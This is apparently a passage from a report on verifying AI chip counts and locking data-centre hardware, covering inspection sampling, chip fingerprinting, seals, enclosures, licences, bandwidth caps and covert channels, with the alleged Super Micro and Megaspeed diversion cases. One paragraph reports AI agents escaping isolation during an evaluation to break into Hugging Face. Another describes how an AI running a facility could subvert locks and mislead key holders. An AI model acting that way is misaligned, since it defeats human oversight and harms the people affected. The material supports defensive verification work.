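| 1. Agree the rules on access and confidentiality | Excuses invented on the day |
| 2. Obtain the inventory before arrival | A list edited to fit what the inspectors find |
| 3. Walk the whole floor | Rooms and racks missing from the inventory |
| 4. Count the servers | Extra or missing machines |
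| 5. Match identities to the inventory | Substituted machines, or one machine listed twice |
| 6. Open a random sample | Empty shells and missing accelerators |
| 7. Run a test on the opened machines | Replicas, broken chips and cheaper chips |
| 8. Record everything and return without notice | Machines borrowed for the day, and later changes |

Inspectors should find the eight extra servers at step 3 or 4, and the eight decoys at step 6 or 7. They won't find the rented machines at any step, because those are in someone else's building.

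### Access, secrecy and notice

Nuclear inspectors have worked under similar rules for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its model Additional Protocol of 1997 allows *managed access*, in which the host may shield commercially sensitive information or information that would help someone build a weapon. The agency must still be able to get credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there.

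The New START treaty between the United States and Russia applied a similar idea to counting. The host told visiting inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads before the inspectors counted them, so that the inspectors learned the number without seeing the design.

Counting accelerators requires even less disclosure, because inspectors don't need to see any model or data. Before a server is opened, the operator can switch off screens, hide customers' names and lock away the disks, and the accelerators' memory loses its contents when the power goes off. But inspectors do need access to every rack and every locked room, and the rules should specify in advance what happens if the operator refuses. According to Jensen Huang, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its no-sale list because of blocked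 inspections.

The length of notice matters because a prover can use the time to move hardware. The Additional Protocol normally requires at least 24 hours' notice, which can fall to two hours for another building on a site that inspectors are already visiting. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, also lets the agency make some routine inspections with no notice. Suppose the 64 missing accelerators are 100 km from the example hall. They fill eight servers, which fit in one lorry. A prover with a day's warning could probably have them back in their racks before the inspectors arrived, but would struggle to do so with two hours' warning.

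The inventory should list each server's rack position, serial number and accelerators, and the verifier should have its own copy before inspectors travel to the site. From then until the inspection ends, the operator should record every hardware move. Otherwise a prover can explain any discrepancy as a transfer not yet recorded.

### The floor walk

Financial auditors check a warehouse in two directions. They look for items from the stock list on the shelves to see whether the listed goods exist, and they look for items from the shelves on the list to see whether it is complete. A verifier needs to check machines in both directions for the same reasons.

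In the version with extra servers, the hall holds 136 machines but the inventory lists only 128. An inspector who samples from the inventory will find a genuine server with eight genuine accelerators every time, even after opening all 128. To find the eight unlisted machines, the inspector has to start with the machines in the hall and check them against the inventory.

At four servers to a rack, which is common for machines of this size, the 128 declared servers fill 32 racks and the extra eight need only two more. Inspectors following a guided route could easily miss two racks in a large building. They should bring a floor plan and account for every room on it, including storage, loading bays and rooms the operator says belong to another tenant.

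Inspectors also have to get close to the machines. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips have no notable physical attributes and are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. From the doorway, a rack of accelerators looks much like a rack of storage servers, so a quick tour allows only a rough count. If the operator says a rack holds something else, the inspectors can add a few of its machines to the list they will open.

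### Four ways to identify a chip

After counting 128 boxes, inspectors still have to check that they are the 128 on the inventory. They can use four kinds of identifier, which differ mainly in how hard they are to fake.

| Identifier | How the inspector reads it | What a prover needs to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | By eye or with a scanner | A moved or reprinted sticker |
| Serial number in software | From the driver | Administrator rights over the host |
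| Cryptographic identity | As a signed answer to a fresh challenge | A link to the genuine chip, or its extracted key |
| Fingerprint | As the result of a test run on the chip | A link to the genuine chip, or a very accurate imitation of it |

Labels are quick enough to check on every server. They expose honest mistakes and duplicate entries, but they identify only the object they are stuck to. The serial number that the driver returns is a self-report. Checking a chip's cryptographic identity is much stronger evidence in person than over a network, because once the inspector has disconnected the server's cables, the server can't relay the challenge to a chip in another building. A valid signature then has to come from inside the box. The remaining risk is that the prover has extracted the key from the genuine chip and sold the chip.

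A *fingerprint* could address that risk. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and a program can measure the differences. *CPU-Auth (2026)*, a paper on identifying ordinary processors, rates such fingerprints as less secure than a dedicated security component but far cheaper to use on a large scale.

The most relevant test, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), used an H200, the same accelerator as in the example hall. The chip's many processing units race to add one to a shared counter, and each unit records the value it reads. These values show the order in which the units reached the counter, which varies from chip to chip and so serves as a fingerprint. The verifier chooses a number, the *seed*, that determines which part of each unit takes part in each round and how long it waits first. A new seed gives a new fingerprint, so the prover can't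 replay an old one. Someone has to record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before the sale, and the verifier then uses each seed only once.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, 480 runs in all. They treated eight of each ten runs as the registered record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. The better match of two runs was right 100 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval whose lower bound is 98.5 per cent.

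This is a good result for a first version, but 24 chips is a small sample. At the lower end of that interval, about 15 of the example hall's 1,024 accelerators would fail to match. Each chip could also be confused with 1,023 others instead of 23, and Tee and Happel expect larger numbers of chips to require more fingerprints per chip. They haven't established that a fingerprint stays the same after a chip is transported, changes temperature or is switched off and on again. The last of these matters because an inspector has to switch a server off to open it. They also can't yet rule out that someone could produce a chip's fingerprint by simulating the chip, without having it.

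Two other results support the general idea but don't fill these gaps. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40 (2026)* describes two cards of the same model with almost identical average memory delays, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles. A classifier could still tell them apart every time from the pattern of delays across each card's processing units. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation (2026)* reports that a similar pattern barely changed on newer Blackwell chips under heavy load. But it covers only two chips, of two different products, so it doesn't show that the method can separate chips of the same model.

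Tee and Happel designed their fingerprint for remote location checks, but its running time is a serious problem for that use. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a prover who made it 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of distance under the formula in the previous section. An inspector beside an unplugged server doesn't have this problem, because they already know the distance.

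The H200s in the example hall probably have no registered fingerprints. Inspectors could record the chips' fingerprints on the first visit, ideally after checking the signatures. Later visits would then show whether the same chips were still there, but not whether they were the chips on the original invoice.

### How many servers to open

Opening all 128 servers would be the most reliable method, but each has to stop running first. If a team needs half an hour to open, check and restart each server, inspecting the whole hall would take 64 hours, while a sample of 20 would take 10.

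In the decoy version, 8 of the 128 servers are fakes. If the inspectors open servers at random, the first is genuine with probability 120/128. If it is genuine, the second is genuine with probability 119/127, and so on. Multiplying the first 20 fractions gives 0.246, the chance that all 20 servers are genuine, so the inspectors find at least one decoy about 75 per cent of the time. If they open 40 servers, the chance of finding one rises to about 95 per cent.

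| Servers opened | Chance of finding a decoy if there are 8 | Chance if there is only 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 8% |
| 20 | 75% | 16% |
| 40 | 95% | 31% |
| 60 | 99.5% | 47% |

The last column shows why a verifier must first decide how large a discrepancy matters. If there were only one decoy, the inspectors would have to open 122 servers, nearly all of them, to be 95 per cent sure of finding it.

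The chance of detection also depends on how the prover distributes the missing chips. If it removed one accelerator from each of 64 servers, half the servers in the hall would be incomplete, and opening five servers would expose the gap 97 per cent of the time. A prover who wants to avoid detection will therefore empty a few servers completely. This reasoning holds only if the inspectors count all eight accelerators in every server they open.

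For a very large population, the arithmetic is simpler. If a fraction *p* of the machines is faulty and the inspectors check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a fault rate of 1 per cent, 300 checks find a fault with 95 per cent probability. The formula doesn't depend on the number of machines, so 300 checks are as good for a million machines as for 50,000. For the example hall, it slightly underestimates the chance of finding a decoy by opening 20 servers, giving 72 per cent instead of 75, because it doesn't account for each genuine server opened making the next one more likely to be a decoy.

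But at a fixed percentage, more chips can go missing unnoticed as the fleet grows. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, a 1 per cent fault rate means 1,000 missing chips, almost as many as the example hall contains. Inspectors checking that fleet one chip at a time would need to examine about 4,600 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 64.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every decoy they open. If they miss a convincing replica one time in five, the chance of exposing the scheme with a sample of 20 servers falls from 75 to about 66 per cent. The test at step 7 is there to catch such replicas. The inspectors unplug the network, start the server from a drive they brought, ask each accelerator for a signature, and run a short calculation that uses its full memory and speed. A shell or a cheaper chip will fail at least one part of this test.

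The figures also hold only if the prover can't predict the sample. The verifier should draw the sample itself, after the inventory is fixed and the inspectors are in the building, and the inspectors should go directly to the chosen racks. If the operator learns the list the evening before, it needs only enough genuine servers to fill those positions.

Repeat visits raise the chance of finding a decoy. If the decoys stay in place and the verifier draws a new sample of 20 each time, the probability of finding at least one is 94 per cent over two visits and more than 98 per cent over three.

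### Dummy servers and moved labels

The Super Micro prosecution is the largest known case of alleged decoy hardware. In March 2026, prosecutors charged the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others. The alleged route to China ran through a front company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and a broker has pleaded guilty, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. What follows is the prosecution's account.

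Prosecutors say that a team filled a warehouse with thousands of replica servers to mislead auditors. The genuine servers had already left for China in unmarked boxes. Fortune (2026) reports that the group arranged the team's meals and van transport. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes surveillance footage, cited in the indictment, of a man using a hair dryer to loosen a serial-number sticker so that he could move it to a dummy server.

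According to TechRadar, the indictment alleges that the person assigned to the August 2025 audit was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, and that one of the defendants sent him photographs and videos of the dummies with their false labels. Prosecutors allege that by the time of the audit, more than $510 million worth of servers had already gone to Company-1 and on to China in a few weeks of April and May alone (Nonpro Archive, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026).

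The audit, as described, consisted of the audited party's own report with pictures. If nearly every server in the warehouse was a replica, an auditor who picked one machine and tried to turn it on would almost certainly have exposed the scheme, so sample size was irrelevant to this failure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, later told Super Micro that Company-1 was diverting its orders. TechRadar reports that dummies were displayed again at a second audit, but that this time BIS put a hold on the company's shipments. The warning came before the second audit and did not result from the first. BIS carries out *end-use checks*, visits to confirm that exported goods are with the declared buyer and serve the declared purpose, and how much a check can confirm depends on what the official does on arrival.

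Who employs the auditor also matters, because a seller has little commercial reason to look hard for a problem that would make it lose a large buyer. In December 2024, The Information reported that NVIDIA had asked Super Micro and Dell to verify that their Southeast Asian customers still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune (2025). Super Micro was thus checking its own customers while, prosecutors allege, one of its senior executives was helping a customer cheat. The company is not a defendant. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Deception, 'dummy servers' enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges*, reports that the prosecutors describe repeated deception of both corporate compliance staff and the authorities.

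### What NVIDIA counted at Megaspeed

NVIDIA also visits customers itself, and Megaspeed is the best-documented example. According to an account carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwell GPUs, but by the same account, NVIDIA's teams saw only a few thousand of these when they visited Megaspeed's data centres.

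So more than 60,000 had to be elsewhere. An NVIDIA official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the warehouse totals matched the number missing. In mid-November 2025, NVIDIA said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs "are where they are supposed to be", as quoted by Crypto News Navigator.

That may be true, since it is normal for new chips to wait in storage until a data centre is finished. But an outsider can't check it without the warehouse count. They would also want to know whether anyone opened the boxes, because the Super Micro defendants allegedly used a hair dryer to move the labels on sealed cartons.

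Huang's claim a year later that NVIDIA had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs is stronger than what he had said about customers in general. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* quotes an earlier statement that the company had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion". A full count can be compared directly with sales records, while a sample supports only a probability, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many sites NVIDIA visited and how it chose them. Dan Traficonte of Northeastern University told CBS News that diversion could still have happened despite NVIDIA's tracking if Megaspeed had sophisticated enough ways around it.

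Estimates of chip diversion differ widely. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Vanguard USA reports that an NVIDIA spokesperson put the diversion found in recent court cases at less than half of 1 per cent, a figure that excludes any diversion that never reached a court. If 1 site in 200 were diverting chips, an inspector choosing sites at random would need about 600 visits for a 95 per cent chance of including one. An inspector guided by intelligence or odd sales records would need far fewer visits, but finding nothing at those sites would be weaker evidence about the rest.

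NVIDIA plans more visits to customers' facilities. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the company will inspect them after shipments arrive, and will use data from Fleet Intelligence to help confirm identities and locations during BIS inspections. An inspector with this data can go directly to the machines that have stopped reporting. The data shouldn't replace the floor walk, because it covers only servers whose operators installed the software.

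### After the inspectors leave

A careful inspector can confirm that an accelerator looks and calculates like an H200 and produces the cryptographic signatures expected of one, but can't see whether a circuit inside the chip was altered at the factory. Counting the machines also doesn't show what they were working on before the visit, because the operator has to shut a server down before anyone opens it.

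The larger gap is time, because an accurate count can be out of date within days if the operator moves the hardware after the inspection. Tom's Hardware lists cases in which companies took accelerators out of servers after an inspection, and mentions an accusation that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits before shipping the GPUs onward.

If inspectors visit the example hall on a fixed date every 90 days, a prover can run 64 accelerators at another site for almost the whole period and return them in time. The undeclared computing they do equals what the entire hall can do in five and a half days. Unannounced visits at the same average rate make this riskier for the prover. With a 1 in 90 chance of a visit each day, it has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 90 days without one.

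Where visits can't be frequent enough, Scher and Thiergart propose continuous monitoring, using cameras trained on the chips and joint control of every entrance that equipment can pass through. Their precedent is the START arms-control treaty, which provided for permanent monitoring at the gates of missile plants. American inspectors watched the plant at Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union and later Russia, from 1988 to 2009, first under an earlier treaty and then under START. Missiles are much easier to spot at a gate than accelerators, which a person can carry out by hand, so guards at a data centre would have to search bags as well as lorries. Scher and Thiergart also suggest moving AI chips into a small number of facilities, whoever owns them, so there are fewer gates to watch.

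## Locking the hardware so that the limit holds between inspections

*Locked compute* is hardware physically restricted so that nobody can extend it, reconnect it or use it beyond a stated limit without leaving a trace. If inspectors find the lock intact on their next visit, they know that the result of the previous inspection has held since then.

Some locks only leave evidence, while others stop the hardware from working. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider evidence sufficient for checking past use, if the prover wants to keep its cheating secret. Cankaya gives the condition for deterring such a prover. If *P* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the gain from cheating, the prover has no reason to cheat when

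*P* × *C* > *G*.

Evidence of a violation does not deter a prover that has decided to leave the agreement openly. Against such a prover, a lock has to disable the accelerators before anyone can bypass the lock.

### Settings and wiring

Suppose the operator of the example hall connects it to the internet through a port that can carry 400 gigabits per second, but configures the port to pass only 1. The claim about the outside link is true until someone with administrator rights changes that setting. If the only cable out of the hall instead ends in equipment that can't go faster than 1 gigabit per second, someone has to carry new hardware into the room to break the limit.

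In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to reports that OpenAI and METR published in August. The agents couldn't have done this if their machines had had no physical route to the internet. Locking the hardware requires a limit that software can't change.

Wiring can also restrict data to one direction, using a connection called a *data diode*. In the version Cankaya describes, the sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser, so no software on the receiving side can send anything back through it.

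RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies the same principle to a whole facility, using strict partitions between systems, with data diodes where they meet. RAND considers the technology proven enough to start building now. Such a facility is harder to use day to day because it has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A commercial cloud provider could hardly operate this way, because its customers upload new software every hour.

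Firmware is harder to change than settings but easier to change than wiring. A modern chip won't run firmware that lacks its maker's signature, so the prover can't simply install its own. But Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker with physical access can sometimes make a chip accept firmware that should fail the signature check. A limit set in firmware therefore also needs a lock on the box.

### Guarded rooms and seals

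High-security buildings already have many of the features a verifier would want. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for protecting AI models from theft, calls for double-door entrances that stop one person from following another in, protected cable routes, and shielded enclosures around the racks that hold the most sensitive models.

These measures keep thieves out, but a door log kept by the prover is only a self-report. Aarne suggests tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access and door controls that they can check. Cankaya would have someone continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch and whether anyone has moved the verifier's cables. Data centres usually have cameras already, so the main expense is paying people to watch the footage.

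A seal is a tag, wire or film that is hard to remove and replace without visible damage. Nuclear inspectors have used seals for decades. In the example hall, inspectors could seal the lid of every server they have opened, fix the server to its rack with another seal, and cover the unused network sockets.

Seals also let inspectors build on earlier inspections. Without them, a team that opens 20 of the 128 servers has to start again on the next visit, because the operator could have emptied those 20 in the meantime. With intact seals, the team can open 20 different servers on each visit and will have seen inside all of them by the seventh.

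Petrie and Aarne say that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but that doing this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators would probably be noticed. Suppose someone can open and restore a seal unnoticed 90 per cent of the time. Emptying eight servers then succeeds 43 per cent of the time, while taking one accelerator from each of 64 servers succeeds about once in 850 attempts. These figures assume that each seal carries a separate risk of detection. But Cankaya warns that a state can rehearse in secret on copies of the equipment, and a technique it has perfected may work as well on the sixty-fourth seal as on the first. He therefore treats seals as one layer of protection among several.

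### Enclosures that react to tampering

A seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it, but a *tamper-responding enclosure* monitors itself. A typical design has a fine mesh of conductors in its walls and a sensor that measures the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling or cutting into the walls changes the measurement and triggers a response within milliseconds. A battery keeps the sensor working when the power is off.

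The right response to tampering depends on what the lock is for. Erasing the chip's private key protects secrets and stops the chip from signing further attestations, but the accelerator can still run computations. To prevent further use, the enclosure has to damage the chip permanently. A speaker at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented a working response of this kind for accelerators.

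Some enclosures need no battery because they derive the key from tiny irregularities in the wall's material, so breaking the wall destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne point out that reading the wall may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Losing the key disables the accelerator only if the chip needs the key to decrypt something essential, such as its firmware. Even then, a single leaked copy of that firmware could let every chip of the same model run without the key.

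Tamper-responding enclosures are a mature product for small security modules that store banking and government keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM model had been broken. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they couldn't estimate the cost per device.

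Accelerators are harder to enclose because they give off so much heat, up to 700 watts for an H200 and 1,200 for the newer B200. The enclosure needs openings for air or for liquid-cooling pipes. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. They also suggest using radio waves to check that nobody has disturbed the foam.

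Radio monitoring has been tested in the laboratory. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), a transmitter inside a computer's case sends out a signal, and a receiver records it after it has reflected off everything inside. The received signal serves as a fingerprint of the interior, and a large change in it triggers an alarm. The published detection tests used metal probes, so they don't show how well the method detects other materials. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) warns that a determined attacker might build or simulate a copy of the interior to learn what the alarm would miss. The paper adds a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves, and reports that this made the system both more secure and more sensitive.

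TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. According to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on LessWrong, its product prevents modifications to AI chips even at the scale of nanometres. This is the company's own description, and no independent test appears to have been published. Small security modules have a track record that a verifier can rely on today, but enclosures for 700-watt chips do not yet have a comparable one.

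### Fixed sets

In RAND's *fixed set* proposal, an accelerator can exchange data only with the other members of a fixed group. Petrie and Aarne describe how encryption could enforce this. The operator declares which accelerators will communicate, and each accelerator's security processor looks up the public keys of its approved partners. It then creates a random session key, sends it to the partners in a form that only they can decrypt, and uses it to encrypt everything its accelerator sends. A chip outside the group may receive the data but can't read it.

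An outside authority can handle the key lookup. The operator then has to report every cluster before it starts work, and the authority can attach limits on bandwidth or time. But an attacker who extracts the keys from one member can read what that member's partners send to it and forge messages in their names.

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's connection to the wider network would take work equal to about 0.5 per cent of the chip's computing power. They put the figure at about 3 per cent for NVLink and about 11 per cent for the chip's own memory.

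In the version of the example with extra servers, a fixed set of 1,024 chips would prevent the 64 unlisted H200s from training jointly with the others, though the 64 could still work with one another. The hall's chips weren't made to enforce a fixed set, so the operator would need to replace the network cards in all 128 servers. The new cards could control traffic between servers, but not the NVLink traffic within a server.

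### Licences that expire

A licence lock makes an accelerator stop, or run very slowly, unless it has recently received a signed permission. O'Gara and colleagues see this as a way to build confidence that everyone else is complying. The issuer can make renewal depend on evidence, so a chip that has gone missing, or whose owner refuses an inspection, stops working when its licence runs out.

The length of the licence determines how much undeclared computing is possible. Suppose 64 accelerators disappear from the example hall just after a renewal, and the next renewal requires a check that only chips in the hall can pass. With a 30-day licence, the missing chips can do as much work as the whole hall does in 1.9 days. With a one-week licence, they can do about 10 hours' worth. But a short licence makes an honest operator more vulnerable to faults in the licensing system, since a week-long fault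 could stop every machine.

Licences can also support a claim about the maximum number of chips a prover is running, which attestation can't. If every chip of a given model needs a licence to run and the issuer has granted the prover 1,024 licences, the prover can't run more than 1,024 of its own chips of that model. This limit doesn't cover older chips without the lock, such as today's H200s, or chips that the prover rents from someone else.

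An attacker will look for the part of the chip that checks the licence and try to disable it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of independent security blocks spread through each accelerator, so that there is no single part to attack. The blocks use signatures and nonces, as attestation does, to reject forged or old licences. Petrie says the blocks can be built from standard circuit components, but the proposal is still a design. Manufacturers could adapt the firmware of existing accelerators much sooner to make them require licences, but this would give weaker protection against someone who can open the machine.

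### FlexHEG

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) combine several of these locks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing each accelerator and its memory in a secure enclosure with a second, smaller chip, the *guarantee processor*. This processor monitors the accelerator's use and checks it against agreed rules. It can issue a signed certificate that the rules were kept, and it can block work that breaks them. The designers call it flexible because the rules can change later if enough of the parties named in advance approve.

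The strongest version puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne call this an *interlock*. The verifier then needs to trust the guarantee processor, but not the accelerator's internal workings. This raises the problem of finding a chip that two rivals would both accept. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority.

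They consider an added cost of 1 to 2 per cent acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation requires it, and 20 per cent with strong political support, though these are targets rather than measured prices. They also wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the biggest wave of data centre construction. But they estimate that new accelerators with flexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in the most advanced AI work. Even if a manufacturer had started when the report came out in April 2025, this wouldn't have happened before the end of 2028. Petrie and Aarne therefore pay particular attention to parts that could be added to existing servers, especially a replacement network card.

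### What a cap on the outside link prevents

A bandwidth cap needs no new chips. The example hall already has such a cap if its only outside link can't carry more than 1 gigabit per second. How much the cap restricts the prover depends on what the prover is trying to send.

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers learned in training) occupies 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at 16 bits per parameter. Transferring it over the link takes 16,000 seconds, about 4.4 hours, so a prover can send a complete copy to an outside cluster overnight.

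Training the model jointly with that cluster is much harder. In ordinary large-scale training, every group of accelerators calculates corrections to the model, and the groups combine them after each step. At the same precision, the corrections take up another 2 terabytes. If a step takes 30 seconds of computing, the hall and the outside cluster would then wait 4.4 hours for the corrections to transfer, leaving both idle more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

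*Low-communication training* avoids most of the waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then exchange only the accumulated changes. With one exchange every 500 steps, the sites in the example would compute for 4.2 hours, then spend 4.4 hours on the transfer. Compressing each change from 16 bits to 4 would cut the transfer to 1.1 hours. The resulting model may be somewhat worse for the same amount of computing. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) predicts a moderate loss from training over much lower bandwidth. The 1-gigabit cap therefore prevents close coupling with an outside cluster but still allows some kinds of joint training.

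A lower cap would also affect honest work. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) assumes that one accelerator of the H200's generation can produce 2,000 tokens per second, so the whole hall could produce about 2 million per second. At roughly 4 bytes per token, this output would take up 7 per cent of the link as plain text, though the formatting around each token can make the output many times larger.

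| Capacity of the link | Time to send the 2 TB model | Plain text it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 31 million tokens per second |
| 30 megabits per second | 6.2 days | 940,000 tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 5 kilobits per second | About 100 years | 156 tokens per second |

At 1 megabit per second, even a compressed exchange between training sites would take 46 days, so joint training of this model would be impractical. But the hall could then deliver only about 1.5 per cent of the text it can generate. At any of these speeds, the prover can still send instructions to rented machines and receive short answers.

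The locks therefore cover different parts of the example claim. The table assumes that an inspection has just confirmed 1,024 accelerators in the hall.

| Lock | 64 chips leave the hall | 64 chips arrive | The prover rents chips elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded doors and cameras | Can stop or record it | Can stop or record it | No effect |
| Seals | Reveal opened or moved servers | Reveal use of sealed sockets | No effect |
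| Fixed set | The 64 can still work with one another | Excludes the 64 from joint work | Excludes the rented chips from direct joint work |
| Expiring licences | Stop the 64 if they fail a check at renewal | Stop the 64 if they have the lock | No effect, because the owner has licences |
| Cap on the outside link | No effect | No effect | Slows joint work but lets instructions through |

The cap also depends on the guards at the door, because a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

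### Leakage from a sealed site

Data can leave a building without using the official cable. Circuits emit radio waves, and their power use creates small signals in the electricity supply. Sound travels through air, metal and cooling water. Researchers have sent data by all these routes. In one case, they sent 100 kilobits per second through a concrete wall using only the radio emissions of ordinary memory chips. A prover that hides purpose-built transmitters in its servers could send data much faster.

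MIRI's survey aims to hold hidden communication below a few kilobits per second, because eliminating it altogether would be far more expensive. The argument rests on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the maximum rate *R* at which a channel can carry information:

*R* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

*B* is the width of the frequency band, *S* the strength of the signal and *N* the strength of the noise. A verifier can reduce *S* with metal walls and filters, and increase *N* by transmitting noise. Restricting a band 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second requires noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Only the verifier knows exactly what noise it is transmitting, so only its sensors can subtract that noise and search for a hidden signal underneath.

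The proposed defences include a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, filters on the power cables, gaps between racks to block vibrations, and a tank where the cooling water falls through air, which interrupts sound travelling along the pipe. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. At that price, equipment for the example hall's 32 racks would cost $140,000 to $600,000, although MIRI's estimate is for a newer type of rack. Guards and inspections would be extra and may well cost more than the equipment. The estimate comes from a three-week literature review, and MIRI says that the parties to an agreement would want to build and attack a prototype before relying on the design.

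At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each would take more than three years to leak. But the same channel could carry about 13 million tokens of text a day, which is plenty for reports, passwords or instructions. MIRI's target would protect against the theft of a large model and against joint training, but not against a prover whose secret project only needs to send out short results.

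The permitted traffic may hide a larger leak. AI systems don't always produce exactly the same output when they repeat a calculation, so a verifier who checks the output by rerunning it has to accept small differences, and a prover can encode messages in them. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* estimates that this could carry tens of megabits per second from a fully used cluster. That is thousands of times MIRI's target, and at 30 megabits per second, the 2-terabyte model could be sent out in less than a week. Until someone finds a way to block this channel, better shielding will do little to protect a site with a busy outside link. Network taps are the tool for recording and checking the permitted traffic.

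### Remote shut-off, repairs and keys

An operator that accepts a lock gives someone else partial control of its equipment. Fear of a remote shut-off is strong enough that the Chip Security Act expressly avoids requiring a kill switch. Enclosures can address part of this concern. In flexHEG, the mechanism that responds to tampering is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it over a network. Licences don't provide the same protection, because the issuer can shut down the hall by not renewing them.

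Sharing the power to renew among several parties helps, but the effect depends on how many must agree. If three parties must all agree, any one of them can shut the hall down by refusing. If two are enough, no single party can, but two can combine against the third.

Operators may also fear that the lock could be used to spy on them. The FlexHEG proposal calls for publishing the guarantee processor's design and doing the checks inside the enclosure, so that only a signed result comes out. Cankaya's radio and sound sensors would likewise send the verifier only an alarm. Both designs are sensible, but an operator still has to confirm that the installed device matches the published one.

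Maintenance is a more routine problem. If 5 per cent of accelerators failed each year, the example hall would have about 51 failures, roughly one a week, and each would require someone to break a seal or open an enclosure. Larger enclosures make this worse. An enclosure with 8 accelerators would have a 66 per cent chance of getting through a year without a failure, compared with 2.5 per cent for one with 72. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, so that an enclosure can stay closed after a few failures.

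A prover can also report a working accelerator as broken and take it elsewhere. The rules should therefore require a witness for each repair, a matching serial number and signature for the replacement, and the surrender or destruction of the old chip. If an enclosure destroys its contents, the operator also risks losing good accelerators to false alarms. If each of 1,024 enclosures had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per year, the hall would lose about one good accelerator a year.

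Locking the hardware is harder if an AI system runs the building, because it may control the door badges, cameras, network settings and work orders. It can also send in a technician who has good reason to think the job is genuine. Guards need a list of approved work that the AI doesn't control, and the cameras that watch the locks should use a separate network. The keys that sign licences and rule changes should be kept on machines the AI can't reach and controlled by people who can refuse to sign. Those people also need an independent review of each change, because if they rely on the AI's summary, the AI can get their signatures without having the keys.

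## Measuring from outside: power meters, network taps and who controls the sensors

Between inspections, a verifier can measure what goes into a building and what comes out. Accelerators use electricity, give off heat and need a cable to send out their results. A sensor on any of these gives the verifier evidence beyond the prover's own report, but only if the prover can't change the reading before the verifier sees it.

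### Testing a sensor for independence

A verifier can test a sensor by tracing how a reading gets from the physical quantity to the verifier and marking every point where the prover could change it. There are usually five such points. The prover may be able to route the electricity, heat or data around the sensor. It may also be able to tamper with the sensor itself, the electronics that turn its signal into a number, the memory and clock that store the number, or the connection that carries it out of the building.

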